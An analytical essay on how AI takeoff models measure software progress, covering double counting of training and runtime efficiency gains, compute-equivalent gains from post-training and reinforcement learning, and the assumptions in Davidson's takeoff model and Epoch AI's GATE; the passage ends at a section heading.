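Frontier developers have mostly chosen stronger models over cheaper ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running leading models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned more. Training budgets also grew, so this trend doesn't cleanly show how developers use software gains. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that, with the cost of running the benchmark held fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast as they did without that restriction.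 Progress on AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, was only 15 to 20 percent slower.

### Counting one gain twice

In a takeoff model, training compute determines how capable the AI researchers are, and runtime compute limits how many can work at once. Multiplying both kinds of compute by S may count one gain twice if S comes from a measurement of training efficiency.

Take the case in which parameters and data benefit equally. After a gain of k, a lab can train its next model with j times less compute than before, where j is anything from 1 to k. Its effective training compute rises by k/j. The model is √j times smaller, so the same chips run √j times as many copies. Whatever j the lab picks,

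(gain in effective training compute) × (gain in copies)² = k

With k = 16, the lab can have 16 times the effective training compute and no extra copies, 4 times the effective compute and twice the copies, or the same effective compute as before and 4 times the copies. A takeoff model that multiplies both quantities by S, here 16, gives the lab 16 times as much of both. Under the tradeoff above, that would take a training gain of 16 × 16², or 4,096.

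This overstates the error somewhat. A lab that trains a smaller model can use the leftover training compute to overtrain the model or run more copies. A stronger model may also do the work of several weaker ones, which is a good reason to count it as extra research labour in a takeoff model. But the amount to count depends on how much more useful a stronger researcher is, which can't be determined from the training gain alone.

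Multiplying runtime compute by a separate factor is legitimate when the factor represents separate improvements, of which there are many. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than having the large model write them one by one. Engineers have also found ways to compress the cache of intermediate results that a model keeps for text it has already processed, and to waste less memory storing it. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer digits. Developers can also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of these make an existing model cheaper to run without making it more capable.

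Other improvements directly affect only training. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gets a model to the same capability in fewer steps, but a finished model of that size takes as much compute to run as before. Reducing the compute needed to run a model also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate large numbers of answers during this kind of training.

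A modeller who wants a separate rate for running costs can't take it directly from the price data, because the falling cost of a fixed capability already includes savings from the smaller models that better training made possible. Of the 3.2-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, a threefold training gain would account for a factor of √3, or about 1.7. That would leave a factor of about 1.8 for everything else, including overtraining and distillation. If training efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, its square root would account for the full 3.2, and the price data would contain no evidence of a separate gain.

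## Counting post-training improvements as compute

After pretraining, developers improve a model by fine-tuning it on selected examples, training it to reason, teaching it to use tools such as a web browser, and writing programs (called scaffolding) that split a task into parts and pass them between copies of the model. A takeoff model that leaves out these post-training enhancements understates software progress. To include them, a modeller has to convert gains such as a better score on arithmetic problems into FLOP, the unit used for everything else in S.

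*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates a compute-equivalent gain for more than a dozen post-training techniques. Tom Davidson, whose takeoff report came out the same year, wrote the paper with researchers from Epoch AI and elsewhere.

### One gain, step by step

The method has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score without the enhancement.
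2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same C and measure the new, higher score.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where an enhancement helped a small model beat a larger one. Each such case gives a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement.

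One of their examples comes from a 2021 experiment by Karl Cobbe and colleagues on school maths problems. Cobbe's team had a small GPT-3 model, with 6 to 7 billion parameters, write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model, the "verifier", to predict which solutions were correct. For each new problem, the small model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. This system outscored a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that the team had only fine-tuned to give correct answers. OpenAI had trained all the GPT-3 models on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to size, and the large model had used about 26 times as much. The verifier therefore counts as a more than 26-fold gain in training compute.

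Training the verifier took only about 0.05 percent as much compute as pretraining, but using it raises the compute per problem to about 200 times that of a single answer, because each problem takes 100 attempts and 100 ratings. The large model uses 26 times as much compute per answer as the small one, so the enhanced system uses nearly 8 times as much compute per problem as the large model it outperforms.

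Sometimes no pair of models gives a convenient comparison, and Davidson and colleagues had to interpolate. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues improved on this kind of verifier by having people check every step of a solution, where earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right. Scores rose by about 8 percentage points. With the older kind of verifier, a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points are worth

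200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times as much compute. The table shows how much the gains and their costs vary.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Runtime compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools such as a calculator and search engine (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and maths, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
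| Verifier | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200× |
| Verifier trained on each step | About 8 over the ordinary verifier | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Scaffolding that searches over possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on coding | None | 80× |
| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI's 2026 survey puts the usual gain from a single technique at 5 to 30. The very large figures mostly come from cases where extra pretraining barely raises a score, so almost any improvement looks equivalent to a huge amount of compute. For example, fitting a straight line to the results of Google's maths model Minerva gave a gain of 1.2 million on one benchmark, a figure Davidson and colleagues did not believe. For agent tasks such as browsing the web, C′ doesn't exist, because a bare language model can't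 do them however much compute went into it.

The smaller figures have problems too. The step-by-step prompting result relies on a comparison with Google's largest PaLM model, which was trained on too little data for its size. A better-trained large model would have scored higher and made the gain look smaller, and Davidson and colleagues found much smaller gains with newer models. Researchers who invent a technique also tend to report the benchmarks on which it does well. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative together. Combining estimates partly cancels out random errors, but not the effect of favourable benchmark selection, which pushes every estimate in the same direction.

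### Why the gains don't multiply into a yearly rate

A modeller who multiplies the gains from the post-training techniques that appeared in a given year will quickly get absurd numbers for how fast post-training raises S.

The benefits of techniques that help with the same task overlap. Fine-tuning Minerva on cleaned scientific text gave a gain of about 5 on a set of school maths problems. Also having it generate many solutions and submit the most common answer raised the total only to about 6. On a set of science and maths exam questions, the same addition raised the gain from 5 to 12. When DeepMind's AlphaCode team added six techniques to a coding model one after another, the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent, although three of the additions lowered the score slightly. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns but found too few studies of combined techniques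 to measure them.

Techniques that help with different tasks don't multiply either. Suppose ten enhancements each give a tenfold gain on a different tenth of all tasks. Multiplying these gains gives ten billion, but only one enhancement applies to any given task, so the gain on every task is tenfold.

Some gains may also run out. A developer can introduce majority voting only once, and Davidson and colleagues doubted that anyone would find a much better way to pick among candidate answers. They saw more room for improvement in tools, training data and agent designs. Nobody has established how far post-training can improve a base model before further gains require a better one. The research equation puts no ceiling on these gains, so a takeoff model would not account for one.

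Finally, some of these gains come from using more compute at runtime. In AlphaCode's tests, a small model that generated a million candidate programs per problem beat a model with 100 times its training compute that generated a thousand. That counts as a compute-equivalent gain of over 100, but it came from generating 1,000 times as many samples, without any new idea. If a modeller included this gain in S, software would appear to improve whenever a lab chose to use more compute on each answer. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would then have to run fewer AI researchers.

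### The yearly figures that exist

Lifland still attempted an estimate. He looked at the enhancements introduced between 2020 and 2024, guessed how their effects might combine, and arrived at a gain of about 10x per year. He thought this figure deserved very little weight because of the limitations above, and he left it out of the results he combined into his overall rate. He mentioned it mainly as a reminder that a software estimate should account for post-training in some way.

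Anthropic has published a lower number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which sets out when the company will strengthen its safeguards, includes an estimate of how fast effective compute grew from 2018 to early 2024:

4.2 (physical compute) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35 times a year

The first two factors come from Epoch AI's research, and the third is an "informal estimate" with no derivation. Including the third raises software progress from 2.8 to 8.4 times a year, which doubles the growth rate in orders of magnitude and so doubles r if research input is the same. Anthropic had no metric for post-training improvements, so elsewhere in the policy it requires a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements.

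Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, has no separate factor for post-training. A footnote illustrates a year of normal progress with a threefold rise in compute and a threefold rise in algorithmic efficiency. This is only an illustration, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has revised its estimate.

Dividing Anson Ho's guess of 10 times a year for all software progress by the 2024 pretraining estimate of 3 would leave about 3.3 for post-training, which seems to support Anthropic's number. But some newer estimates that mostly cover pretraining are 10 or higher, which would leave no gain for post-training.

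### The gain from reasoning models

Post-training's biggest success is the reasoning model, which developers train by reinforcement learning (RL) to work through a problem before answering. The model attempts problems, usually ones with answers that a program can check, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then found the point on the curve that matched the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1. Across several models and benchmarks, this multiplier ranged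 from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

Reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than their predecessors, so nearly all of the tenfold gain would count as software progress. But the gain is a single jump, with no obvious number of months to spread it over. It is also uneven, with no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined and the largest improvements in fields such as maths, where answers are easy to check.

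Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running the newer model with extended thinking off and then on. They attributed roughly half of the jump to training and half to longer thinking, which would mean a factor of about 3 from each. But even with extended thinking off, the newer model writes two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the half attributed to training also comes from writing more. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared the same two models at equal output length and found the older one only slightly behind. In one example, most of the improvement came from reasoning about 30 times as long.

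The training in Ord's comparison was still useful, since it taught the model to make good use of the extra length. But a takeoff model should account for the compute that the extra length uses. If each AI researcher writes 30 times as many tokens, the same chips can run only about a thirtieth as many researchers. Multiplying S by 10 while leaving the number of copies unchanged would therefore overstate the gain.

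### Reinforcement learning as software or as compute

When reasoning models were new, modellers could ignore the compute used for RL. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the RL phase of its R1 model, while leading labs often spent tens of millions on pretraining. RL compute then grew very quickly. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. According to the digital agency Digital Applied, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

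A modeller can count the gain from RL at that scale in two ways. If C covers only pretraining compute, all of the gain goes into S. If C covers all training compute, some of the gain comes from using more compute, and only the rest goes into S.

On a chart OpenAI published with o1, 100 times more RL compute raised the score on a maths competition from about 33 to 66 percent, while 100 times more runtime compute raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. Ord concludes that RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as runtime compute to produce the same improvement. Using older estimates of how runtime compute compares with pretraining compute, he roughly estimates that a millionfold increase in RL compute improves performance as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Each tenfold increase in RL compute is then equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 100^(1/6),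 or about 2.15.

Suppose a lab keeps the same base model and RL method and increases RL compute tenfold three times. Pretraining compute is set at 1.

| RL compute | Growth in total training compute | Software gain if C is pretraining only | Software gain if C is all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.09× | 2.15× | 1.98× |
| From 0.1 to 1 | 1.82× | 2.15× | 1.18× |
| From 1 to 10 | 5.5× | 2.15× | 0.39× |

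Effective compute rises 2.15-fold in every row under every method, but the methods give very different software gains. If the middle row covers a year in which research input doubled, counting only pretraining as compute gives an r of 1.1, just above the threshold for accelerating progress, while counting all training compute gives 0.24. A sensible lab would stop adding RL before reaching the last row, where software seems to get worse because 5.5 times more pretraining would have raised effective compute much more than the 2.15-fold gain from RL.

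A modeller can easily mix the two methods by accident, for example by multiplying S from a study that counts only pretraining compute by a forecast of total training compute. In the middle row this gives 2.15 × 1.82 = 3.9, when the true gain is 2.15. The opposite mistake is to pair a software rate that excludes RL with a forecast of pretraining compute, which leaves the gain out altogether.

Counting all training compute seems the better choice for modeling a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The lab in the example discovers nothing new between one row and the next. If its whole gain goes into S, the model will project the gain forward as though research had produced it, but repeating it would take another tenfold increase in RL compute. Even the 1.98 in the first row is partly a one-time gain from moving a little compute into a use that had received almost none.

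Better RL methods do belong in S. In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI cited an experiment in which an improved RL algorithm raised scores more than twice as fast, per OOM of compute, as a common older one. The experiment used far less compute than o1, but if the same held at the frontier, a tenfold increase in RL would count as a factor of 2.15², or 4.6. The software gain in the middle row, with all training compute counted, would then rise from 1.18 to 2.5. Epoch AI thinks RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3, largely through better and more varied training tasks. It also thinks Ord's ratio is based on too few data points for strong conclusions.

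The amount of compute also depends on whether it is measured in FLOPs or chip time. RL spends much of its time generating answers, which leaves more of a chip's capacity idle than pretraining does. For its estimates of training costs, Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed in pretraining and 5 to 20 percent in RL. At the midpoints, a FLOP of RL takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining. Measured in chip time, the lab's training compute in the middle row grows 2.5-fold, and its software multiplier falls from 1.18 (a gain) to 0.86 (a loss).

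### What the 2026 data can separate

Outsiders can rarely do this accounting for real models. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same base, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, so pretraining can't explain any difference between them. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* credits the improvement to more training, more complex RL tasks and new learning methods, but doesn't break down their contributions. The same problem arises on a larger scale with OpenAI's models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o as their base, and attributes 18 months of gains to post-training and more RL compute. Ho and Berg thought that o3 might have a newer base, GPT-4.1, in which case some of its gain would come from pretraining.

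Measured capabilities have improved faster since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have also grown faster. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

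Neither trend holds compute fixed, so neither gives a rate for post-training efficiency. Epoch AI's 2026 survey offers no new estimate of that rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizable share of compute spending and labs can no longer increase it so cheaply. If that is right, a modeller who treats the faster trend as a faster rate of software progress is extrapolating a rise in RL compute that a fixed stock of chips could not supply.

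## Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and Epoch's GATE

In her 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when somebody would train transformative AI, which she defined as AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. She estimated the compute needed for training from comparisons with biological systems. Her median was 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. She modeled algorithmic progress as a steady fall in that requirement, which halved every two to three years.

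That is about half the speed that Hernandez and Brown had measured for image classifiers, where the compute needed halved every 16 months. Tom Davidson quotes Cotra's reason in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. Researchers working on a standard image test get strong feedback on their ideas, and she expected researchers to be less efficient at reducing the compute needed for something nobody had done before. This judgement matters because, over 20 years, a 30-month halving time cuts the requirement 256-fold, while a 16-month halving time cuts it about 33,000-fold.

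In Cotra's forecast, algorithms improve over time regardless of how much research is done. Davidson wanted to know what happens once AI systems do some of the research, so in his Full Takeoff Model the rate of software progress depends on how much research people and AI systems do.

### Compute in units of 2020 algorithms

Davidson kept Cotra's way of stating requirements and made a unit out of it, the 2020-FLOP. The size of a training run in 2020-FLOP is the number of operations a developer would have needed to train an equally capable system with 2020 algorithms. The software level S is the number of 2020-FLOP that one actual FLOP is worth, so

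2020-FLOP in a training run = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × S

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI, meaning AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks, takes 10^36 2020-FLOP. This is ten times Cotra's figure for transformative AI, because he thinks AGI is harder to build. He puts the requirement for AI that can do 20 percent of those tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, at 10^32 2020-FLOP. These requirements stay fixed as software improves, so if S reaches 100, a developer can train AGI with 10^34 actual FLOP.

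The model puts all algorithmic progress into S and has no place for an entirely new approach to AI. The phrase "with 2020 algorithms" also allows for some further research. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson imagines giving the experts of 2020 two to five years to experiment with the larger amount of compute before they design the training run. The requirement already includes whatever they would learn in that time, so a modeller who also counts it in S counts it twice.

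The choice of reference year is harmless within one model, but it can cause errors when someone uses a number from another model. Converting a requirement from 2020-FLOP to 2025-FLOP means dividing it by the growth in S between those years. If software doubles every 30 months, S grows fourfold, and a requirement of 10^36 becomes 2.5 × 10^35. At the eight-month doubling time that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, S grows 181-fold, and the same requirement becomes 5.5 × 10^33.

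### A measured return, cut in half

Davidson's equation for software research is the simplest case of the one Charles Jones proposed, with λ = 1 and β = 1/r:

S = (Q/Q₀)^r

Q is all the research input so far, and Q₀ is its value when S was 1. The full model also allows λ below 1, in which case the threshold of 1 applies to λr instead of Davidson's r alone. He points out that this hardly affects the conclusion, because historical data determine λr, so a lower λ requires a higher r to fit the same history.

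To estimate r, Davidson needed growth rates for software and for research input. For software, he used Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time, which is 52 percent growth a year. His percentages are continuous growth rates, so he can add and divide them. For input, he used Tamay Besiroglu's dissertation, which counts the researchers who published papers in three fields and weights them by scientists' salaries in their countries. After Davidson's correction for inflation, yearly input from 2012 to 2020 grew 20 percent a year in computer vision, 36 percent in language processing and 42 percent in research on graphs. Computer vision is the field that matches the software measurement, so he estimated r as 52/20, or 2.6, which he rounded to 2.5.

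The denominator, growth in research input, is poorly measured. Dividing 52 percent by the other two growth rates would give 1.4 and 1.2, although this would compare efficiency in vision with the number of researchers in another field. Davidson suspected that all three rates were too high. An author of one paper may not be a full-time researcher, and salaries by country don't reflect that many of the new researchers were young. The equation also needs cumulative input, which had probably grown more slowly than yearly input. Correcting these problems would raise r.

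He then cut r to 1.25, following Cotra, on the grounds that progress towards AGI would be about half as fast as progress on ImageNet. His second reason is that researchers may tend to measure progress where it is fastest. He also notes, against the cut, that some new algorithms save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. None of these reasons is a measurement, so his simulations draw r from a range of 0.8 to 5. He puts the chance of a temporary software-only singularity, in which software improves faster and faster on roughly fixed hardware, at about 65 percent. Using 2.5 instead of 1.25 would make AGI arrive about three years earlier.

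He applies the discount inconsistently. In the main forecast, software for training AGI starts out doubling every 2.5 years, which he calls conservative because most measurements show doubling every one to two years. But when he argues that superintelligence would probably follow AGI in less than a year, he writes that AI software already doubles roughly every year.

### People, AI systems and experiments

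The research input starts with the people working on AI software, whom the model puts at 1.6 million in 2022. Davidson got this number by multiplying the world's population by 0.02 percent, the share of world output he thought went into this research. He says the true number is 10 to 100 times lower, since these researchers earn far more than the average person. He expects the error to matter little, because the size of the largest training run is usually what limits automation in the model. Input from people grows 20 percent a year until investors and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential, and 25 percent a year after that.

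AI systems take over the work task by task. In a simplified version of the model,

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

where L is the number of human researchers, C is the compute that runs AI systems on software research, in 2020-FLOP, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. At f = 0 people do everything, and at f = 1 only C matters. If C doubles or more each year, so that its growth rate is about 100 percent, it adds f × 100 percent to the growth of research input. That overtakes the 25 percent from human hiring once AI does a quarter of the tasks.

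The full model makes the remaining human tasks more of a bottleneck. With half the tasks automated, total research work rises at least twofold but no more than eightfold, however many AI systems are running. The model also reserves a fixed share of the research for experiments, which use physical compute. S doesn't multiply this share, so better algorithms never reduce the compute an experiment needs. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft doubted that experiments would be such a constraint, because researchers can often predict how a new design will scale from tests that are orders of magnitude smaller than a frontier training run.

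Even with these constraints, software progress accelerates sharply. In the median simulation, software doubles every 2.9 years a decade before AI can automate all cognitive tasks. The doubling time falls to 2.4 years with five years left, 1.2 years with two years left, and about ten weeks in the final year. Davidson ranks the return to software research fourth among the parameters that affect takeoff speed, behind the compute needed for AGI, the gap between the 20 percent and 100 percent requirements, and the penalty for researchers working in parallel.

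### One year by hand

This calculation converts the measured doubling time into next year's software level, assuming that S and Q both start at 1 and that wake-up happens today.

1. A 16-month doubling time is a growth rate of ln 2 / (16/12) = 0.52 a year.
2. Dividing by input growth of 0.20 gives an r of 2.6, which Davidson rounds to 2.5 and halves to 1.25.
3. Cumulative input has been growing 20 percent a year, so researchers are now adding to it at a rate of 0.20 a year. If that rate grows by 25 percent over the coming year, they add 0.20 × (e^0.25 − 1)/0.25 = 0.227, and Q reaches 1.227.
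4. S becomes 1.227^1.25 = 1.29.

Without the halving, S would reach 1.67, almost exactly what a 16-month doubling time gives over one year. The discount therefore removes more than half of the first year's gain.

As a shortcut, Davidson multiplies 1.25 by 25 percent to get software growth of 31 percent a year after the world wakes up. That would take S to 1.37 in the first year. The shortcut is right only in the long run, because Q already includes decades of earlier research and faster hiring takes years to show up in the total.

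At 31 percent a year, software adds 0.14 OOMs of effective compute annually. Davidson expects effective compute in the largest training run to grow about 0.5 OOMs a year on average before any automation, so crossing the four OOMs between his two requirements would take eight years. Automation shortens this to about five years with his best-guess settings. Most of the early growth comes from spending and better chips, which is one reason the model can produce a fast takeoff with such slow software progress.

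### The same S for training and running

Davidson uses one software level for both training compute and the compute used to run AI systems. He describes two feedback loops. In one, better software makes the largest training run more effective, so AI can do more of the research tasks. In the other, better software lets the same chips run more AI systems on each task. The overview in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* also uses a single quantity for software efficiency, which feeds into all the model's effective compute.

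Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that a new algorithm might reduce the compute needed for training but not for running, and says he will ignore the distinction for ease of exposition. The footnote ends with an unfinished reminder to describe what the model does. This is a weak defence of such an important assumption, and his evidence doesn't support it either. He describes the 16-month figure in one place as a fall in runtime compute, but Hernandez and Brown measured training compute.

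When Davidson sets how much compute different tasks require, he assumes that runtime compute typically grows as the square root of training compute. He doesn't apply this relation to software gains, although it would be better than the one he uses there.

While people still do much of the research, the difference may be small, since runtime compute rarely limits automation in the model. The difference becomes large once AI does all the research, as in Davidson's rough estimate of the time to the first software doubling after AGI. He supposes that 20,000 good researchers now take two years to double S, which is 40,000 researcher-years, and that the work needed for a doubling rises a hundredfold to 4 million researcher-years by the time of AGI. If developers train AGI with 10^32 2020-FLOP over four months, then use a tenth of that computing power for software research, they can run about 100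 million AGIs at 10^16 2020-FLOP per second each. These AGIs would do the work in about two weeks, though Davidson puts it at about a month.

With an r of 1.25, a hundredfold rise in cumulative input makes S about 316 times higher. If the compute needed to run an AGI fell only by the square root of that gain, a factor of 18, the same chips would run 5.6 million AGIs and the first doubling would take eight or nine months.

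The square root also raises the threshold for a software singularity. On a fixed stock of chips, research input would grow as √S rather than S, so each doubling would be faster than the last only if r exceeded 2. The measured value of 2.5 is above that threshold, but the halved value of 1.25 is below it. This is close to a worst case, since it ignores separate savings in the compute needed to run models and the extra work of more capable researchers. Cotra's reason for the discount was also about training something new, and it applies much less obviously to running a model that already exists. A modeller with separate software levels for training and running might well discount only the training level.

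### Epoch AI's version, in dollars

Epoch AI built on Davidson's approach in *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy in which an imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. Its software equation is

(1/S) dS/dt = θ S^(−φ) I^λ × (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S₀)

Here I is yearly spending on software research, φ plays the same role as β, and θ sets the overall pace. The last factor starts at 1 and falls to zero as S approaches its ceiling, S_max.

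| | Davidson's model | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms that count as S = 1 | 2020 | Start of 2025 |
| Research input | People, AI systems and experiment compute | Dollars |
| Starting input | 1.6 million people in 2022 | $5 billion a year |
| Starting growth of S | About 25–28% a year | 70% a year |
| Software doublings per doubling of input | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| What S multiplies | Training and runtime compute | Training and runtime compute |

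A growth rate of 70 percent means S doubles about once a year. This is within the 9-to-16-month range that Epoch AI takes from the three older measurements, without Cotra's discount. The $5 billion comes from a guess of 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each.

Epoch AI derives its return of 0.44 from Erdil and colleagues' work. It takes a λ of about 0.4 for Stockfish and returns of about 1.25 across several kinds of software, which gives φ = 0.4/1.25 = 0.32. These figures are for labour, so Epoch AI converts them to dollars by multiplying λ by 0.35, assuming that a 10 percent rise in spending increases research labour by only about 3.5 percent. That makes λ 0.14, and 0.14/0.32 is 0.44. The two models therefore reach the same return of 1.25 for labour by different routes, but their returns for money differ by a factor of nearly three.

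Even with no ceiling, spending would therefore have to grow fivefold every year to keep software growing at the initial 70 percent a year (0.32 × 0.70/0.14 = 1.6, and e^1.6 is about 5). If spending stays at $5 billion, growth falls to 52 percent by the time S has doubled once. Most of the drop comes from ideas getting harder to find, and the rest comes from the ceiling.

This equation does not include AI researchers. Better software speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which gives the planner more to spend. The equation lacks the direct loop in Davidson's model, where better software immediately means more research on the same chips. Epoch AI defends the use of dollars as simpler and as increasingly appropriate once AI replaces human researchers. That seems reasonable, but the 0.35 is then harder to justify. If money buys AI researchers as readily as computing time, the conversion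 should move towards 1 and the return towards 1.25. Users can make this change, since λ is adjustable up to 1.

As in Davidson's model, GATE applies a single S to all compute, and the planner then splits the total between training and running systems. By default, developers can substitute a hundredfold increase in the compute used to run a system for a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a limit. But S has already multiplied both by then, so this substitution doesn't remove the double counting.

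Both models have a ceiling on software, and in both the returns get worse as S approaches it. Epoch AI calls its own figure for the ceiling highly speculative and gives three arguments, which lead to widely different estimates. The first compares a theoretical minimum of about 10^11 FLOP for learning to classify ImageNet pictures with the 4 × 10^21 FLOP a leading system used, which leaves room for about 10 OOMs of improvement. The second, which *GATE* attributes to Davidson, uses Cotra's estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, 12 OOMs less than Davidson's requirement for AGI. The third is that algorithms have improved by about 4 OOMs since 2014 and could plausibly do so again.

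The default follows the most cautious of the three, with a maximum S of 10,000 in the table of settings, although the text beside it gives 100,000. (The table also lists a λ of 0.0625, apparently after swapping the default with the bottom of the range, and a heading puts starting expenditure at $10 billion.) The choice of ceiling matters because software improving tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses it now does, would reach the lower one in four years.

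### Objections to a single multiplier

The reviewer of Davidson's draft objected to the model's central product, because a single S can't describe gains that grow with scale. In experiments by Droppo and Elibol, the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew with compute. From their scaling curves, the reviewer calculated that to match a transformer, an LSTM needs the transformer's compute raised to the power 1.18, with both measured relative to the point where the two designs perform equally well. The transformer is then worth about 10 times as much compute at 10^24 FLOP and about 1,400 times as much at 10^36. Measuring the gain at the first scale would underestimate it about 150-fold at the second. Three such advances before AGI would compound the error to a factor of several million.

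The reviewer proposed making software an exponent on compute instead of a multiplier. That is a big step to base on one comparison between two designs, extrapolated over many orders of magnitude. Davidson's report acknowledges the basic point, as his reason for thinking that halving r might go too far, but he kept the single multiplier. Epoch AI lists the same problem among the limitations of *GATE*, where progress has only one dimension and can't vary with scale.

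The reviewer's second objection was that efficiency measurements miss some of the most important advances, such as prompting a model to reason step by step. That seemed to be a qualitative change that no study of image classifiers could capture, and the reviewer thought a few more such tricks might be enough to reach AGI within years. Reasoning models have since made this objection look better than most forecasts from that time, although much of their gain came with extra compute.

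The third concerned the delay between finding an improvement and using it, which has to shrink towards zero for software to improve ever faster. Davidson assumes that developers can apply new software to all their existing chips immediately. This is plausible for a faster way of running a model, but a better training method has no effect until developers train a model with it. He concedes in the summary that having to repeat months-long training runs could slow progress, though he still expects superintelligence within a year of AGI.

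The reviewer also suggested testing the model by starting it in 2012 and seeing how well it predicted the next ten years. The years since 2020 are a harder test, and the original setting for software looks too slow. With its doubling time of 2.5 years, S grows 2.3-fold in three years. With Ho and colleagues' eight-month doubling time, S grows 23-fold, and most of the newer estimates are faster still. Even the yearly doubling in *GATE* is slower than the lowest central estimate in Ho's 2026 survey, which is a factor of 3 a year.

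Davidson could fairly answer that he was discounting for AGI, and nobody can measure how fast the compute needed to train AGI has been falling. Faster software progress also doesn't show that his r was too low. Investment in AI research has grown quickly too, and if research input and software both grew faster than he assumed by the same factor, r would be unchanged.

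## Epoch's estimates of the returns to software research

Davidson calculated his r for a single field by dividing one growth rate by another. A year later, Erdil and colleagues fitted the research equation to five kinds of software. Much of the later work starts from their results. *GATE* takes its return from them, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from the research group Forethought, draws heavily on them. The five kinds of software did not include language models, for which Epoch AI published an estimate only in late 2025.

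| Field and period | Efficiency doubles every | Research input | r from dividing growth rates | Fitted r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2024 | 15 months | Tests run per day | 2.4 | 0.83 (0.58–1.07) |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | Authors | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | Authors | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | Authors | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
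| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | Authors | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

The interval for Stockfish is calculated from its standard error of 0.15. SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under fixed constraints.

"Efficiency" means different things in different rows. For vision it is the compute needed for training, and for reinforcement learning it is the amount of practice a system needs. Only the other three rows measure the compute needed to run a program, as the feedback loop R = cS requires. Their values of r range from 0.83 to 3.54. The highest value, for SAT solvers, is based on very little evidence. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining a paper's abstract, which says that algorithms contributed at least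 as much as hardware, with the usual rule that hardware doubles every two years.

### Why the chess estimate is so much lower

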